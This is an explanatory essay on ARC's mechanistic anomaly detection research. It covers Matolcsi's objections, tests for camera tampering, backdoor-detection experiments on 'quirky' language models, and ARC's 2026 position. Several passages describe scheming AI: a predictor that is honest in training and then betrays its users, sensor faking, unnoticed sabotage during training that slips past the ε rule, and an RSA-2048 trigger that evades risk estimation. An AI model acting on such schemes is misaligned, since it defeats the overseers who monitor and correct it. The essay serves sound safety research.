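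But the explanation may not contain these separate statements. It might be teleological, meaning that it explains an outcome by saying that a competent agent aims at it, without saying how the agent achieves it. For example, Matolcsi expects to find food on a shop's shelves in the morning because the shop employs fairly competent people to put it there, and he doesn't need to know how they transport it. He argues that in a world full of agents, there is no other way to explain events concisely. But an explanation that consists only of "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" applies equally to protecting the diamond and to faking the footage. Matolcsi never learned how much ARC would require an explanation to include. He expected ARC to answer that it need only include as much as the AI knows, but he couldn't see how to put this into practice.

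ARC's original post distinguishes teleological explanations from the mechanistic ones ARC wants, which account for a model's predictions through its weights. The difficulty remains because the predictor may itself use the shortcut of assuming that competent people usually do what they're paid to do. An accurate account of its weights would then include the shortcut. If the reference set contains vaults with hired guards, the shortcut may also explain many honest cases, so the ε rule couldn't exclude it as rare.

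Matolcsi also never understood what deleting part of an explanation would do to an honest plan. The explanation for why the AI protected the diamond relies on facts such as "gravity is constant", and he doesn't know whether the predicted footage would become incoherent if that fact were deleted. Christiano's 2022 rule seems to forbid this particular deletion, because a sub-explanation must still account for nearly all of the reference set and could hardly do so without gravity.

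Matolcsi says he may have seriously misunderstood the proposal and that his account of deleting actions could be a straw man. He says a version based on deleting parts of the explanation might make sense. But when the team discussed the idea, they usually pictured it, vaguely, as deleting actions.

ARC had considered delegation before Matolcsi joined. In its work on distinguishing mechanisms, ARC noted that however well people protect their sensors, an AI always has a simple way to tamper with them, which is to build an outside agent that wants to do so. ARC still thought that rejecting a method early because of such cases would be a mistake. The outside agent must itself tamper deliberately at some point, so a method that detects direct tampering might extend to the agent. ARC also suggested that people could watch an AI's actions closely for signs of delegation, and ask friendly AI systems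 to build agents that defend the sensors. Watching for delegation is difficult in the vault story, because nobody can understand the AI's actions and an honest plan might also involve hiring people.

Christiano agreed in a 2026 reply to Matolcsi that delegation creates uncertainty, because if an AI builds another AI, neither the first AI nor its users will be sure that the new one is aligned. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned AI will manage to align its successors, but intends to help by developing better alignment techniques, just as it tries to help human researchers.

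This is a reasonable limit on what ARC promises about honest AIs that make mistakes, but it doesn't address the objection to the fragility test. That objection is about plans that succeed *because* someone else tampers with the sensors. If the test couldn't detect such plans, a search that rewards good footage and rejects direct tampering would favour them.

### An honest AI that guards the cameras

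The test can also flag an honest AI when somebody else is tampering. Suppose a robber wants to steal the diamond and make both cameras show that it is still there. The AI's plan has three actions: protect the diamond, guard camera 1 and guard camera 2. If the AI carries out the whole plan, the diamond stays in the vault and both cameras work properly.

If the AI carries out only the action that guards camera 1, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the picture on camera 2, while camera 1 shows an empty vault. The cameras disagree, so the test classifies the AI's honest plan as tampering. If the AI guards only camera 2, that camera shows the empty vault and camera 1 shows the faked picture. A single contradiction triggers the alarm, even though the other six subsets of the plan produce consistent footage.

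The test can show that the footage depends on somebody's tampering, but not whether the AI's actions carry out the tampering or prevent it. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weak spot and had no proposed solution. He considers it a somewhat serious shortcoming, though he worries more that nobody knows how to implement any part of the proposal.

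## Detecting a deceptive model, and whether a detection algorithm exists

A test for sensor tampering doesn't help against a scheming model that leaves the sensors alone and acts once nobody can stop it. ARC hoped that MAD would flag the change in the model's internals in time for people to block the action.

### Beliefs and strategy

ARC's 2022 post gives the example of a network that learns to predict videos but whose real goal is to have as many paperclips in the world as possible. During training, it works out that it needs to predict accurately to survive, so it does. After deployment, it sees that false predictions would help a robot rebellion, which would lead to more paperclips.

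Both behaviours involve the same parts of the network, but Christiano hoped that different mechanisms would explain why its outputs vary. In training, the decision to be honest never changes, so predictions differ between videos only because the network infers different things about them. During the betrayal, predictions vary with what would help the rebellion. A detector that had captured the first mechanism could flag when the second replaced it.

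People could then shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input. Christiano warned that this won't always be enough. Even a temporary shutdown could sometimes cause a catastrophe, and people may be unable to judge the right output for an input even after an alarm flags it.

He expected MAD to catch stranger failures in the same way. For example, a network might predict the world honestly but suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers want to influence predictors like it. It would make sensible predictions until some key moment, when it would predict an error that it expected the makers to introduce.

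### Has the schemer's reason changed?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi doubts that any definition of "the usual reason" would work for a deceptive model. A narrow definition brings back the false alarms over harmless events such as the nanobot battle. A broad one misses the betrayal, because the schemer has always done whatever helped it gain power in the long run, which meant behaving well in training and now means turning on its users. Matolcsi grants that a workable definition may exist in between, but he never understood why ARC believed one had to exist.

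Christiano's distinction answers part of this. His version of MAD seeks to explain the *variation* in outputs on the reference set, and a motive that has the same effect on every input explains none of it. The desire for paperclips explains why the network is honest, but not why it predicts rain in one video and sunshine in another. Christiano's ε rule could therefore leave out the mechanism that changes answers to help the rebellion, and flag any output that depends on it.

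This only works if honesty and strategy are separate pieces of the explanation. Two schemers could behave identically in training for different reasons. One has concluded that honesty pays during training, and from then on it reports whatever it believes. The other considers every possible answer afresh and gives the one it expects to produce the most paperclips, which in training is always the true answer. The second schemer's beliefs affect its answers only through its planning, so an explanation has to include the planning to account for the training data, and that explanation may also account for the betrayal.

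A more detailed explanation could split the planning into smaller claims, such as "the true answer is best because people are checking". That claim stops being true when the betrayal happens, so the detector could flag it. But this much detail might also cause a robber's new drill to be classed as a new mechanism, which is the problem with the narrow definition. Christiano's distinction shows that a suitable definition could exist for some schemers, but not that one exists for all of them.

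His example is also favourable for detection because the network only makes predictions, and an honest predictor's answers shouldn't depend on strategy. An AI that guards a vault is supposed to plan, so its actions in training already vary with its strategy, and the detector would have to distinguish between plans that serve different ends.

Matolcsi adds that a schemer may have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion during training. He thinks it is probably impossible to assemble a diverse enough dataset without such behaviour. How much this matters depends on ε. Suppose ε is 0.001 and hidden sabotage accounts for 0.002 of the behaviour on the reference set. All the other reasons together explain 0.998, which is less than the required 0.999, so every plausibly good set has to include the sabotage. The rule would then miss a betrayal that works in the same way. Raising ε would fix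 this but cause more false alarms, and nobody would know to raise it because nobody noticed the sabotage. The rule could still catch a betrayal that relied on a different mechanism.

### An outline with missing parts

Matolcsi's biggest worry, ahead of any of the theoretical obstacles, is that nobody knows what any of ARC's planned algorithms would look like. This also makes the obstacles hard to argue about.

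ARC had an outline in 2022, which was to apply Christiano's ε rule to an explanation of the model's behaviour. But it lacked the formal notion of explanation that the rule requires, and it had no proven way to find explanations for realistic networks.

Christiano proposed backdoor detection to test candidate algorithms before all of this was settled. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that particular inputs trigger. In his version, the model performs a task on a clean dataset D but also learns to output large numbers on a second dataset, D*. The detector has access to D and must recognise inputs that produce large outputs because of the backdoor.

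In the simplest case, the output is the sum of two independent parts. The ordinary part has a variance of 1 on D, and the backdoor part has a variance of only 0.0001. With ε at 0.001, the rule can leave out the backdoor part, because the ordinary part alone explains 99.99% of the variance. If a new input produces an output of 50.3, the ordinary part contributes only 0.3 of it, so the rule raises an alarm. Real networks don't divide neatly into two parts, and an attacker would try to make the ordinary and backdoor parts hard to separate.

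Christiano suggested making the test harder by having the defender commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker chooses how to insert the backdoor. If the defender still won reliably, Christiano would be considerably more confident that researchers can distinguish mechanisms inside a model. The defender sees the triggering input, which should make the task far easier than inspecting a model for a backdoor that nobody has triggered. In late 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations to detect anomalies. ARC was focusing on backdoors in models whose variance on the training set it could predict by tracking how activations vary together.

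However, backdoor detection avoids both sides of Matolcsi's dilemma. The attacker deliberately adds a second mechanism, whereas a scheming model may use the same planning before and after its betrayal. The harmless inputs also come from the known dataset, so the detector never has to avoid flagging a new kind of harmless event.

Christiano acknowledged that backdoors are artificial and suggested looking for cases where an ordinary model produces the same output in two ways. For example, a language model writes that one event happened at 12:03 and another at 12:04. The model may represent the second event as coming a minute after the first, or as scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours later. A detector that had seen only examples of the one-minute case should flag the 24-hour case.

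### Experiments with "quirky" models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many simple detectors on the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice-like" names) and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another ("Bob-like" names). The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

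The detectors' trusted examples were all Alice-like prompts, drawn from the easiest quarter of the questions and using four names. The test used the hardest quarter, with both Alice-like and Bob-like prompts and twelve new names for each kind. An earlier version of the dataset had only one Alice and one Bob, so a detector could do well by recognising the name. Adding names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock).

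Most of the detectors used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Others used attribution, an estimate of how much the balance between "Yes" and "No" would shift if part of the model's activity were replaced with, for instance, its average value. The team then scored how unusual each result was. One score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far a point lies from the average of the trusted examples, adjusting for how much those examples vary in each direction. Another, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

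The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random Bob-like prompt a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the averages across detectors, rounded to two decimal places, with the best result in brackets:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
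| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Language inference | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

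No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Some scores were low because Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on hemispheres, language inference or science questions, which left little to detect. For the science questions, the correct answer was "true" in over 99% of the easy examples and "false" in over 99% of the hard ones, an extreme shift that the team hadn't intended. But Llama did learn the faulty behaviour for populations and sentiment, and the average detector still did no better, or barely better, than chance on those tasks.

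Detectors that also had unlabelled test data did somewhat better. The best of these averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the best detectors with only the trusted examples averaged 0.852 and 0.762. Having only trusted examples is closer to the situation of catching a betrayal the first time it happens.

Detectors based on activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. On Mistral, the results for the two scores described above had a correlation of 0.97. Attribution is closer to ARC's idea because it concerns how the model arrives at its answer. It did worse overall, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining activations and attribution didn't help.

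One result looks encouraging for MAD. On Mistral, the detector that applied the local outlier factor to activations scored 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.807 where they would differ, so it could detect unusual processing even when the answer looked ordinary. But it may have been reacting to how the model represents Bob-like names rather than to the faulty reasoning that follows.

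These experiments don't test ARC's method, because none of the detectors contains an explanation of how the model produces its answers. The detectors record the model's usual internal activity and flag departures from it, so they can't apply the ε rule, which requires a list of mechanisms to keep or drop. The models also followed a faulty rule of thumb rather than pursuing a hidden goal, and the trusted examples were clean by design.

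The scores also leave the argument about false alarms unresolved, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks hard Bob-like prompts against hard Alice-like ones. A detector could rank these perfectly and still flag nearly all of them if someone had set its threshold using easy questions.

Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably require advances in both detection and evaluation. Detecting rare betrayals requires an especially low false-alarm rate. If one action in a million is a betrayal and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, people will have to examine about 10,000 false alarms for every betrayal.

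### ARC's position in 2026

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post on ARC's blog, largely confirms Matolcsi's main worry. Its author is probably Mike Winer, the only Mike among the full-time researchers listed on ARC's website, and he stresses that he doesn't speak for all of ARC. He lists five ingredients of ARC's plan, with MAD last and marked as optional. He believes a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. But he writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't begin to say how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set MAD aside while they study why models perform well.

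ARC can call MAD optional because it now hopes to deal with schemers mainly by estimating the probability of a catastrophe and training the model to reduce it. Matolcsi's third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, describes a schemer that this approach might miss. The model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. Any input distribution that developers write in advance gives the right factors an astronomically small probability, so the estimated risk is too small to affect training. A working MAD algorithm would examine the model when it received the factors. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledged this problem and expected to need more sophisticated estimates, but he knew of no proposed solution.

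A comment under *Returning to ARC*, apparently by Christiano, describes a way to catch a betrayal as it happens without defining the usual reason. The method uses the estimator to compute the probability that an investigation of the current incident would find something horribly wrong. The estimator would never output that the model "is trying to take over", but the probability should jump when the model starts trying. This would avoid Matolcsi's dilemma in many cases, because an unusual but honest defence of the diamond shouldn't look wrong to an investigator. The method fails if the model can also deceive the investigators. The commenter acknowledges this and says that ARC will eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, which is the original problem of the diamond and the cameras.

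In the post, Christiano writes that ARC hasn't spent much time on such causes recently because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck. That order makes sense, since a detector can't use an explanation nobody has found. But it means ARC has set aside most of Matolcsi's objections to MAD without answering them.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend this to models trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations for estimates that sampling can't provide. They don't explicitly include MAD, so the 10% isn't an estimate of whether MAD will work. Matolcsi reported odds of 10 to 20% among his colleagues in 2025, but Christiano's figure doesn't show that ARC has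 become less confident, because the plan has changed and his estimate includes a deadline. If ARC is going to fail, Christiano sees a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious agenda would work at roughly zero, but he was less dismissive of MAD than of low probability estimation. He had some hope that MAD would produce anomaly-detection techniques that developers could use alongside other safety methods, though he didn't expect it to solve alignment in the worst case.
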